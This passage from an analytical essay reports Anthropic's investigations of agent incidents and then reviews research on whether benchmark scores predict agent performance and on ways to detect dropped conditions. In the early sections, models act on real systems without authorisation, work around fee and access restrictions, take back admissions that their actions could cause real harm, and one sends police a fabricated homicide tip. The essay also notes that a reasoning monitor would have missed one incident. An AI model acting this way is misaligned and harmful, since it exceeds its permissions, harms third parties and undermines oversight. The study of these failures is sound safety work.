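The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the false description and says the model believed it. Anthropic took a similar view in July, largely because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and regretted relying so heavily on what the model wrote.

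For its main evidence, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each clue from the run in isolation. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the clues probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated 1 per cent as signs of the real internet, described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and did not say which the rest were.

The gap somewhat overstates the bias. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, which drew their attention to the question. The copies also saw the evidence without the earlier context, including the false statement that there was no internet access. A model with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence before concluding that the task is real. That can justify some delay, but it hardly justifies the model's habit of treating signs of reality as proof that the simulation was elaborate.

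Other results make an honest mistake a less likely explanation. When Mythos 5 conceded in a replay that its actions might cause real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the concession in 56 per cent of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered this to 1 or 2 per cent when questioned, without any new evidence.

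Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's activations into ordinary language. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of these the translated activations contained a sign that the surroundings were real. The translations can include made-up content, so Anthropic treats this only as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

### Replays with one fact changed

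Replays can also show whether a particular fact would have changed what a model did. Anthropic restarted the runs shortly before or after a harmful step, altered the evidence, and counted how often the model carried on. This is similar to comparing the paired versions in CORE-100.

| Model | Change to the evidence | Carried on without the change | Carried on with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | More signs that the system is real | about 45% | about 45% |
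| Mythos 5 | Plain statement that the system is on the public internet | about 45% | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company has existed for years | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Note from the person in charge that access is prohibited | 69% | 0% |
| Internal research model | Real company's name replaced with an invented one | 94.5% | 100% |
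| Internal research model | Sentence in its own reasoning that the system is real | 94.5% | 0% |

A notice about permission changed Opus 4.7's behaviour much more than further proof that the company was real, which had almost no effect. Most of the behaviour that remained after the notice involved reading data rather than altering it. The change after the notice supports the view that the model had dropped the question of permission.

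A dropped aspect explains less of what Mythos 5 did. Adding signs that the system was real, just before the model committed to publishing the software, raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the system might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it carried on as often as before. It had considered the possibility and acted anyway, which Anthropic calls recklessness. Only certainty that the system was real stopped it, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of replays.

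A stated requirement could also lose its influence within a few steps. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to deal only with systems named in the task, the model stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. An agent may therefore take account of a requirement at the start and drop it later, which a one-question test cannot reveal.

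These replays begin in the middle of runs that had already lasted hours, so the model may partly have been continuing its earlier behaviour. The internal research model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays, each covering up to ten further actions, which suggests that its original decision to stop was lucky. But when Anthropic replayed the moment the model's target disappeared and offered it a way to end the task without penalty, it accepted every time within four turns.

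Such behaviour can occur without a false description of the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests. Digital Trends reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A false tip to the police

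The incidents described so far began with an instruction to break into something. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported incidents from less hostile tasks. Claude models had exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and withheld many details to protect the organisations.

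The best-documented case involves a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a form for tips, but it contained no description of a suspect. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description and asked the police to get in touch.

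The model left out the fact that the form goes to real investigators, who might spend time on a false lead or suspect an innocent person. The text is plausible as an example of how to fill in a form, but it gives detectives false testimony.

The instructions were partly at fault because they prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. Most people would still see that a false tip is ruled out, either because it is destructive or because the rule is too obvious to need stating. The wording of the tip does not show whether the model failed to consider the investigators or considered them and submitted it anyway. The security incidents show that both are possible.

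Nobody was reading the model's output when it sent the tip on 18 July, so the mistake was not caught. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September. The police system had marked the message as spam, so no investigator acted on it.

The other October cases are harder to classify. A model that works around a fee or an access limit has encountered some sign of the restriction, so it is less likely to have missed it. It may have treated the restriction as a technical obstacle rather than as someone's decision. Without seeing the model's reasoning, we cannot distinguish this from deliberate disregard.

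### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

None of these reports shows how often agents misread real tasks. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of this severity, but that ratio would be misleading as a rate. In most of those transcripts, the model could not reach an outside system, so a misreading could not have had the same effect. A useful rate would include only runs in which a model could have acted on a real system and had evidence that it should not. The UK institute's 122 runs are closer to this, but they cover one kind of test, and several of the 19 actions may have occurred in the same run.

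The search also looked for harm, so a case where an agent mistook a real system for a simulated one but did no damage would probably not appear among the incidents. Even serious cases can be missed: Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, did not find one of the four incidents.

Anthropic chose the cases, ran the experiments and interpreted the results. It has an interest in appearing both candid and in control, although its September account is more critical of its models than its July account. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently, with access to the transcripts and to staff. Anthropic also used language models to classify much of the evidence. An automatic monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

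Anthropic's tests before releasing these models did not reveal failures this severe. None of the tests combined mixed signs about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built a simulation that does. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The two newer models did this only after saying they were in a simulation. This time they were right, so the exercise cannot show what they would do if they were wrong.

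## Statistical studies of whether one test predicts another

Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict how its models would behave in the security exercises, but one company's experience is weak evidence about tests in general. Predictive validity is how well scores on one test predict results elsewhere, and researchers measure it by comparing many models on both.

### Correlation, held-out results and general ability

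The simplest measure is the correlation between the models' scores on two tests. Pearson's correlation is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Spearman's uses only the models' ranks. For *n* models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the other, Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. With few models, such figures are very imprecise. A Pearson correlation of 0.5 across ten models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86.

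A stricter method is to fit a formula to some of the models or tasks and check its predictions on the rest, because a formula with many adjustable weights can match known scores by luck.

Neither method shows whether two tests agree only because some models are better at most things. The invented scores below illustrate the problem. In them, general ability is a model's average score on many other tests.

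| Invented model | General ability | Word problems | Agent tasks | Word problems minus general ability | Agent tasks minus general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 30 | 20 | +5 | −5 |
| B | 35 | 34 | 42 | −1 | +7 |
| C | 45 | 41 | 49 | −4 | +4 |
| D | 55 | 51 | 51 | −4 | −4 |
| E | 65 | 64 | 58 | −1 | −7 |
| F | 75 | 80 | 80 | +5 | +5 |

The Pearson correlation between word-problem and agent-task scores is 0.93, but the correlation between the last two columns is exactly 0. Once we know a model's general ability, its word-problem score does not further help predict its agent score.

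Real scores rarely rise point for point with general ability, so researchers fit a line and correlate the distances from it. The result is the partial correlation,

(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃*r*₂₃) ÷ √((1 − *r*₁₃²)(1 − *r*₂₃²)),

where 1 is word problems, 2 is agent tasks and 3 is general ability. In the invented data, *r*₁₃ is 0.977 and *r*₂₃ is 0.952. Their product is 0.93, the same as *r*₁₂, so the numerator is zero.

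However, controlling for general ability can remove some of the effect under study if the other tests partly measure whether a model notices what matters in a situation.

### GSM-Agent

In *GSM-AGENT*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the same school arithmetic problems. They used a language model to split each of 7,323 GSM8K problems into a question and its premises, and turned every premise into a document such as a receipt or a log. In the static version, the model being tested receives the question with all the documents it needs. In the agent version, it receives only the question and must find those documents in a database of 32,315.

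Each search returns the five closest documents, and the agent can page through up to 100. Because many problems share first names, Zhu and colleagues added dates to tell the problems apart. They also removed the names from the text of 30 per cent of the documents, so that searching for a name would not find everything.

One question is how much more Kelly paid than Becky in May 1990. The answer depends on six documents about apples, including two price labels and two discount records, but the question doesn't mention apples. OpenAI's o3 searched for a payment ledger, an electricity bill, lunch payments and membership dues, among other things.

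The table shows six of the 12 models in the main comparison. Each figure is an average over 100 tasks, which most models attempted three times.

| Model | Tool calls per task | Found every document | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.3 | 53% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 10.0 | 52% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.4 | 42% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.9 | 25% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.9 | 8% | 19% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.1 | 9% | 13% |

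Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-5 lost about 33 percentage points compared with the static version, and that some models, such as DeepSeek-V3, lost up to 80. Both must therefore have scored close to 100 per cent when they had all the documents, so nobody could have predicted from their static scores that they would end up 47 points apart as agents. This is partly because the researchers kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved from the documents.

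The difficulty was mostly in searching. With a database one sixteenth the size, o3's accuracy rose from 68 to 80 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 25 to 54, although the arithmetic was no easier. Searching for longer did not reliably help. When the researchers told Kimi K2 to continue each time it tried to stop, its tool calls per task rose from about 5 to 25, but its accuracy rose only from 37 to 40 per cent.

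Returning to an earlier topic seemed more useful. For example, o3 found Becky's discount record when it searched the financial records again with a simpler query. Across models, the share of searches that returned to an earlier topic correlated strongly with accuracy. An extra tool for revisiting topics raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 19 to 46 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from 20 to 11 per cent, possibly because it gave its answer in the required format only a quarter of the time with the tool.

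Failing to find a document is different from leaving out an aspect that is already in view. Anyone who reads the question about Kelly and Becky can tell that the amounts are missing, but a reader of the rope problem could overlook the knots.

An agent that finds the prices and quantities but doesn't account for a discount will confidently calculate the wrong total. This is closer to the error in the rope problem, but common sense could not have supplied the missing discount. The averages also don't show how often a model found every document and then ignored one, which would be a clearer case of a dropped aspect.

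The test also doesn't allow for a sensible response, which is to ask the user for the missing information. Zhu and colleagues excluded Claude Opus from the main comparison partly because it often did this.

### Forecasting agent scores from cheaper tests

The strongest evidence that other tests can predict agent scores comes from *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026). Running a full agent benchmark on a model can cost thousands of dollars, so the researchers looked for a cheap substitute. They collected nearly 60,000 items from 19 non-agent benchmarks, on subjects such as coding, planning, general knowledge and visual puzzles, and used them to predict 14 models' scores on four agent benchmarks.

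PACE selects 100 items for each agent benchmark. It favours items on which models with higher agent scores tend to do better, and items that capture much of the variation between models across the whole collection. A regression then weights the selected items to predict the agent score. To test the method, Song and colleagues left out one model at a time, selected and weighted items using the other 13, and predicted the left-out model's score.

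| Agent benchmark | What the agent does | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions by browsing and using tools | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes reported bugs in real software | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixes bugs described partly with images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | Writes tests that expose a bug | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

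On average, the error was 3.8 points, the rank correlation 0.81 and the share of correctly ranked pairs 84 per cent.

PACE's rank correlations are better evidence that it works than its small errors are, because a method can have a small error and still be nearly useless for ranking models that score close together. Song and colleagues also tried lasso regression, a standard method that chooses and weights items in one step. On SWE-bench Verified, it reproduced the scores of the models it was fitted to almost perfectly. Its rank correlation on left-out models was only 0.15, even though its average error was just 2.8 points.

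Of the 100 items selected to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, a text-only test of fixing software, 63 came from two benchmarks of visual puzzles and web pages. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already handle the coding items, so those items did little to distinguish between the models. This suggests that an item can predict well because strong models pass it and weak ones fail it, even if it has little in common with the agent's task.

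PACE acknowledges that its main signal is how the models rank in capability, and it does not control for general ability. It is therefore good evidence that cheap tests can help someone choose between models, but it doesn't show that a particular weakness carries over from one setting to another. None of its 19 benchmarks is a collection of school word problems.

### Predicting success on individual tasks

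Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted whether an agent would succeed on a particular coding task. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each test-taker an ability θ and each problem a difficulty β. The probability of success is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is 2 higher succeeds 88 per cent of the time.

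Ge and colleagues modelled an agent's ability as the sum of one number for the language model and another for its harness. They estimated each new task's difficulty from its description, the software involved, the correct solution and the tests that check it. They judged the predictions by AUC, which measures how well the predicted chances separated successful attempts from failed ones.

Accuracy declined as the cases became less familiar. For new pairings of a known model with a known harness, the AUC was 0.92 to 0.93. For new tasks from a known benchmark, the best version of the method reached 0.76 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark. For entirely new benchmarks, the best results were 0.70 and 0.74. Simple baselines based on average success rates did worse in every case, with AUCs of 0.57 and 0.64 on the new benchmarks.

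These forecasts use agents' results on other agent tasks, so they don't show that a word-problem score would work as a predictor. The method also measures ability on a single scale. An agent that solves difficult tasks but often misses unstated requirements would fail certain tasks more often than the formula predicts, because the formula has no term for that weakness.

Ge and colleagues note that the checks on coding tasks often cover requirements the description doesn't mention. On SWE-bench Verified, predictions based on a language model's ratings of the tasks had an AUC of 0.79 when the model saw only the description, and 0.85 when it also saw the solution, the tests and the software. Hidden requirements may account for some of that gain, but the evidence is weak because leaving out only the tests barely changed the result.

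### Weak and unstable correlations

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether word-problem scores predict performance on real tasks. It compares the GSM8K scores of base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, with the finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The correlation was weak and not statistically significant. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were no better as predictors. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU but differed by 30 points on the agent benchmark.

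This is evidence against using GSM8K to choose a base model for an agent. It is weaker evidence that the abilities are unrelated, because the models' GSM8K scores were close together and later training could have changed their ranking. The problems were also standard rather than problematic.

Qin and colleagues had more success with questions made from agents' work, such as choosing the next step in fixing a bug. They report that scores on these questions correlate closely with how well the finished models perform as agents.

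*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) compared three static tests of long-text understanding with agent tasks in searching, coding, reasoning and using tools. Agents accumulate long records as they work, so the two kinds of test should draw on overlapping abilities. Across ten models, the correlations were mostly weak. The exception was a moderate correlation between a static test that involves keeping track of repeated references and the reasoning tasks, which also consist of extracting facts from long documents.

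Their method makes the result hard to interpret. They took each pair of models, calculated the absolute difference between their scores on each test, and correlated those differences. Absolute differences don't show which model did better, so a pair in which one model scores ten points higher on both tests counts the same as a pair in which each model scores ten points higher on one test.

The Pearson correlation between the published average scores is about 0.46, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.24 to 0.84, which is too imprecise to show whether the relationship is weak or strong. When the agents had only the tools designed for each kind of task, the correlation with the same static scores rose to about 0.69. When they had to choose from every tool in the study, some models did much worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the reasoning tasks fell from 61 to 24 per cent, while GPT-5's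 stayed at 64.

Rankings can also change between two versions of the same test. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. Teams could see their scores on a public test, and the organisers then ran a hidden one. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.69 for planning (20 teams) and −0.13 for carrying out tasks (13 teams).

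With so few teams, the interval around −0.13 runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, and Patel and colleagues call the result only suggestive. The planning result is firmer, but average scores still fell by 11.3 points on the hidden test. The public test also separated the teams poorly, because the 20 teams had only eight different scores. The paper also cites an analysis of six agent benchmarks that found rank correlations between them of 0.32 to 0.85, so even agent tests sometimes predict one another poorly.

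### Why some forecasts succeed

Much of the difference probably comes from how researchers choose the predictor. PACE searches tens of thousands of items for those that rank the models in the same order as the agent benchmark. Qin and colleagues, and Li, Ming and colleagues, used whole tests designed for another purpose. A test's total score can predict badly even if some of its items predict very well, particularly if most models already get nearly everything right.

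How well one test predicts another also depends on what stays the same between them. Song and colleagues ran every model in the same harness, so differences in agent scores came mainly from the models. In the maintenance competition, the teams designed their own agents and could adjust them to the public test. Ge and colleagues predicted new combinations of model and harness well because they had already seen results for each model and each harness. Forecasts were less accurate when the task changed. The general agents had to choose from many more tools.

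The successes and failures are therefore compatible. General ability can predict how models rank across many tasks while leaving much of their performance in a particular setting unexplained. Dropped aspects of a task might explain some of the rest, but so might poor searching, confusion over tools or chance.

### What remains untested

None of these studies correlates failures on problematic problems, or missed unstated requirements, with how often the same models misread tasks when working as agents. The closest results are for standard problems, and they are discouraging. The tests of everyday decisions and the tests of agents have some models in common, but too few to estimate this correlation.

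These studies all examine whether models that do worse on one test also do worse on another. They do not examine whether a model misses the same kind of aspect in a word problem and in a real task, or whether the same mechanism causes both failures.

A direct study would give the same models matched word problems and agent tasks. Both would test each kind of aspect, such as objects that can't be divided or material that a join uses up. Both would also include versions where the aspect makes no difference. These versions are essential, because the ranking of models on CORE-100 changed once the scoring penalised them for applying an aspect where it didn't matter. Overall agent pass rates would not be enough, since agents also fail for other reasons, such as mixing up identifiers.

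The study would need about 30 models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5. It would need more if many of them came from the same family, because results from related models are not independent.

Comparing the kinds of detail that each model overlooks would test more directly whether the same blind spots recur. If a model often divides indivisible objects in word problems but rarely forgets that joining things uses up material, it should show the same imbalance when it works as an agent. General ability could not easily explain this pattern, because a generally weak model would tend to do badly on both.

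## Tests of methods for detecting a dropped aspect

Catching a dropped aspect before anyone acts on the answer would make users safer, whether or not word problems predict real failures. The usual checks can't do this because they test only the mathematical model as written. Finding an omission requires other information about the situation, such as the original text, general knowledge or the user's answers.

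### What a compiler catches

*The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (Dai, Yan and Lin, 2026) measured how many errors get past Lean's compiler, which checks that a statement is well formed. DeepSeek V4-Pro translated 186 problems from undergraduate textbooks into Lean. Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether each translation meant the same as a reference version. If a translation did not compile, Opus judged what it would mean if its form were repaired.

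| Opus's judgement | Compiler accepted | Compiler rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the reference | 95 | 61 |
| Different meaning | 16 | 14 |

The compiler gives no error message when a translation's only fault is a dropped condition. It rejected 75 of the 91 faulty translations, but 61 of those had the right meaning and only broke a rule of the language. Of the 30 translations with the wrong meaning, it accepted 16 and rejected 14, which also broke a rule of the language.

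When Dai and colleagues gave the model the compiler's error messages and let it retry, the share of translations that compiled rose from 60 to 76 per cent. The number that compiled with the wrong meaning fell from 16 to 10. The feedback is unlikely to explain that fall, because the compiler had reported no errors in those 16. In the new run, 14 of the 16 were correct and eight other translations compiled with the wrong meaning, so variation between runs probably accounts for much of the change.

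The reference version can also be wrong. One problem asks for a proof that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* is never a whole number. Its reference version instead added 1/(*n* + 2) *n* times, which is a different sum, so the comparison counted the model's correct translation as an error. Most real tasks have no reference version, so a practical detector has to work without one.

### Translating back again

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) test whether a logical formula keeps the meaning of the rule it translates. A language model first translates the rule into a formula. In a separate call, without seeing the rule, it describes the formula in ordinary language, and in another call it translates that description into a new formula. A solver then searches for a case in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists,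 the translation passes. Otherwise, the model is given the rule, the description and both formulas, decides which step lost the meaning, and redoes the work from that step, up to three times.

The researchers tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Across both models and both sets of rules, 57 per cent of translations passed at first and 83 per cent after repair. GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step, and located the fault in the original translation in 97 per cent of its wildlife diagnoses. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the share of wildlife rules that passed rose from 79 to 95 per cent.

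A pass is limited evidence that a formula matches the rule, because the solver compares the two formulas only with each other. Suppose a model leaves the limit on drivers out of the school-trip program. The description will specify the cheapest vehicles with at least 120 seats, the new program will also lack the limit, and the solver will find the two programs equivalent. The check can expose the omission only if the model happens to restore the limit when it turns the description back into a program. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which is serious for dropped aspects because the method mainly tests whether a translation is stable.

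As a partial remedy, they used a small language model to compare each rule directly with the description of its formula. After repair, the model judged the two unrelated or contradictory for 15 per cent of the translations that passed and 31 per cent of those that still failed. The figure for passing translations was also 15 per cent before repair, so there is no sign that repair worked by making both formulas agree on a wrong version. But the small model is unreliable on legal text.

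One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's translations without knowing which had passed. One of the 14 that passed had a minor error, and so did three of the 11 that failed. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The other eight that failed were sound, and presumably failed because translating them back changed the meaning.

### Comparing clause by clause

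A more direct way to find an omission is to list everything in the source and look for each item in the formal version. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *FYAN*, do this for Lean statements. A language model first breaks the source text into objects, conditions and claims, and supports each with a quotation. It does this before it receives the Lean version, so that version cannot influence the list. A program divides the Lean statement in the same way. The language model then pairs the items and classifies any differences, and the program bases its verdict on the worst one. If the text requires *x* > 0 and *x* < 1 but the Lean version contains only *x* > 0, the condition *x* < 1 has no match and counts as an omission.

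Zhao and colleagues compared Fyan with a direct judge, the same language model asked for a verdict without these steps. They used 300 statements, half of which experts had labelled unfaithful. They then relabelled all 300 under a stricter standard that requires a translation to restate the text with only obvious changes of form.

| Labels | Checker | Unfaithful statements caught | Faithful statements rejected |
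|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | Direct judge | 123 of 150 | 8 of 150 |
| Experts' | Fyan | 131 of 150 | 39 of 150 |
| Stricter | Direct judge | 131 of 206 | 0 of 94 |
| Stricter | Fyan | 160 of 206 | 10 of 94 |

By the experts' labels, Fyan caught eight more unfaithful statements than the direct judge but raised 31 more false alarms. Even that gain is doubtful, because some of Fyan's runs produced no usable record. If those runs count as acceptances, Fyan caught 82.7 per cent of unfaithful statements and the direct judge 82.0 per cent. Fyan's advantage is clearer by the stricter standard, but Zhao and colleagues devised that standard, built Fyan around it and did the relabelling. The direct judge's instructions also contained the standard, though.

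Fyan missed 46 unfaithful statements, all because the language model had classified a real difference as a harmless change of form. Listing the clauses separately prevents a condition from disappearing unnoticed, but somebody still has to judge whether two clauses mean the same thing.

Fyan can also reject a reasonable assumption because the text doesn't state it, a weakness that matters more for everyday tasks. One textbook exercise asks for a proof that every normal operator on a complex inner-product space has a square root. The book assumes throughout that such spaces are finite-dimensional, but the exercise doesn't repeat this. A translator added the condition and the experts accepted it, but Fyan rejected it. This policy is defensible for a library of theorems, where an unstated condition could mislead later users. Under the same policy, however, Fyan would reject a solution to the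 rope problem that allowed for knots, because the text never mentions them.

### Specialised checkers for optimisation programs

Li, Guo and colleagues designed OptArgus to find faulty programs that still reach the right optimal value. A coordinating language model passes each program to up to four specialists, which examine the objective, variables, constraints and code. They work from a list of 83 known types of error and must tie each finding to evidence in the text, formulation or code. Another step removes duplicate findings and ranks the rest. For comparison, the researchers gave the same language model the whole list and program in a single call.

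OptArgus's specialists wrongly flagged 71 of 484 correct programs, while the single call flagged 250. When the researchers planted one error in each of 1,266 programs, OptArgus's first finding identified the exact type of error in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the single call.

Results on the 6,292 programs that models had actually written were less impressive. Li, Guo and colleagues report F1, which is

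2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of flagged programs that are faulty and *R* is the share of faulty programs that the checker flags. OptArgus scored 0.617 and the single call 0.521. But about a third of these programs were faulty, so a checker that flagged every program would have *P* of about 0.33 and *R* of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.50. The single call was hardly better than that.

OptArgus did better on constraint errors, which include forgotten requirements. Its F1 on these was 0.579, whereas flagging everything would score 0.17. The experts labelled only broad classes of error in these programs, so the score doesn't show how often OptArgus found a constraint that the text left unstated. To find the missing limit on drivers, the specialist has to realise that vehicles need drivers, which the original modeller missed. The specialist's list prompts it to look for unstated rules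 but cannot name every one.

In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector instead of instructing a model to act as one. They first confirmed that asking a model to reconsider its own work is not enough. Three rounds of reflection corrected 66.7 per cent of programs that failed to run or had no feasible plan, but only 21.4 per cent of those that ran but solved the wrong problem.

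For their detector, they took a small language model and trained it to give each program a score *R* for how well it fits the problem description. In training, it saw one good and one bad program for the same problem, and the training raised

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*R*(good) − *R*(bad))),

which is close to 1 when the good program scores much higher. On three collections of problems, the trained scorer had AUCs of 0.74, 0.82 and 0.83 in telling right programs from wrong ones. The same language model without this training managed 0.55 to 0.62.

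Zhou and colleagues then used the score to decide when to search for a better program. The search can go back to the general approach as well as patch the code. On one set of complex problems, GPT-4.1 Nano's accuracy rose from 41 to 83 per cent.

The detector's weak point is its training labels. Zhou and colleagues sampled several programs for each problem and labelled those that reached the known optimal value as good. With eight drivers available, a school-trip program that omitted the driver limit would still reach that value, so the detector would learn to accept the omission. They partly compensated by planting errors in good programs and labelling the results as bad. They also measured accuracy mostly by optimal value, although the gains held up when people audited the formulations of 100 problems.

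### Surprisingly easy solutions

An omission can also be detected from its effect on the result. Removing a constraint from an optimisation program leaves the optimum unchanged or makes it look better, because every plan that was allowed before is still allowed. In the school trip example, the missing constraint lowers the cost from £1,450 to £1,200. A school that paid £1,450 last year has reason to ask why the new plan is so much cheaper.

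In mathematics, provers can similarly help detect a faulty translation, because such a translation is often suspiciously easy to prove or disprove. *Formal Conjectures* therefore runs the AI prover AlphaProof on new submissions and regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements already in its collection.

They also add small statements with known answers to test each new definition, and the collection now contains 2,144 of these. Such a test would have exposed the faulty definition of polynomials with odd coefficients, because anyone trying to prove that *x* + 1 qualifies would have found that the definition excluded it.

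An easy proof is weaker evidence of an error in the statement when the prover is better. Suppose errors have made 40 statements in a collection easy to prove. If a prover solves those and two genuine open problems, 40 of its 42 proofs point to an error. If a better prover solves the same 40 and 60 genuine problems, only 40 of its 100 proofs do. Provers are already improving. In a fixed set of 100 open problems from the collection, early runs with three AI systems solved none, but the maintainers have since reclassified 17 as solved, three of which turned out to have been settled earlier.

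In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) test translators on deliberately wrong statements. They take a valid step from a mathematical argument, alter it so that it no longer follows, and have a model translate both versions into Lean. A faithful translation of the altered step should be false, so if a prover can prove the translation, the translator has changed the meaning.

In one example, the altered step drew a false conclusion from premises that included 3^*x* = 5. Kimina, a specialised translator, had correctly made *x* a real number in the original step but made it a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies the equation, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false conclusion became provable. All four specialised translators often turned invalid steps into provable statements, and those that handled valid steps best did this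 most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less often.

The method can prove that a translation is wrong without a reference version or human judge, provided that the altered step really is invalid. Passing the test doesn't prove that a translation is right, because, as Cornish and colleagues point out, a translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every valid step and "0 = 1" for every invalid one would pass. The test also can't catch a dropped detail if dropping it doesn't change whether the statement is true.

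### The cost of a false alarm

A detector that is told which aspect to look for can mark correct answers wrong when that aspect doesn't apply. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues audited the language models that graded answers to everyday decisions. They told a judge what the requirement was, then gave it correct answers to scenarios from which they had removed that requirement. For example, a car must be at the car wash to be washed, but someone going there for a gift card can walk. The judge marked 95 of the 96 correct answers wrong.

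Such a judge could look almost perfect on scenarios where the requirement does apply, so a detector's results on answers that omit nothing matter as much as its results on omissions. OptArgus's most useful result is probably that it rarely flags errors in correct programs.

Zhao and colleagues consider false alarms cheap, because the model only has to translate the statement again. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, show that the cost can be higher. They study a loop in which a model keeps revising a translation until it passes every check. Let *c* be the share of problems for which the loop returns a correct translation, and *w* the share for which it returns a wrong one that has passed. Now add a check that rejects a share *f* of those correct translations and accepts a share *m* of the wrong ones. If the model proposes the same translations in the same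 order as before, the new share of wrong translations that pass is at least *mw* and at most

*w* + *cf*.

For example, suppose *w* is 0.2, *c* is 0.7, and the new check accepts half the wrong translations and rejects a tenth of the correct ones. The share of wrong translations that pass could fall to 0.10 or rise to 0.27. It rises if the correct translations that the check rejects are replaced by wrong ones that pass.

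Xu and colleagues also traced cases in which a correct first draft ended up wrong. In each case, a false alarm sent the draft back for revision. The loop could then keep a harmful revision because no check covered the change, because the relevant check missed it, or because the revision removed a compiler error. When a revision removed a compiler error, the loop sometimes accepted a change of meaning that its judges had already flagged. Asking an assistant "are you sure?" about a correct answer may carry a similar risk.

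### Reading the model's activations

If a model represents an aspect that its answer leaves out, a detector might find that aspect in the activations. Probes can often distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but they may only pick up information that is already available from the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much adding activations improves a strong detector that works without them.

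That detector combined the text of the question and answer, the probabilities the model gave to its words, and how closely repeated answers agreed. The researchers tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on facts about cybersecurity. They used AUROC, another name for the AUC used for probes, to measure how well the detector ranked wrong answers above right ones.

When Llama 3.1 8B had to recall the codes of known attack techniques and software weaknesses, a detector using only its activations had an AUROC of 0.915. The output-based detector reached 0.971, and adding activations raised this to 0.975. On multiple-choice questions, the output-based detector did less well and adding activations helped more, raising its AUROC from 0.769 to 0.808.

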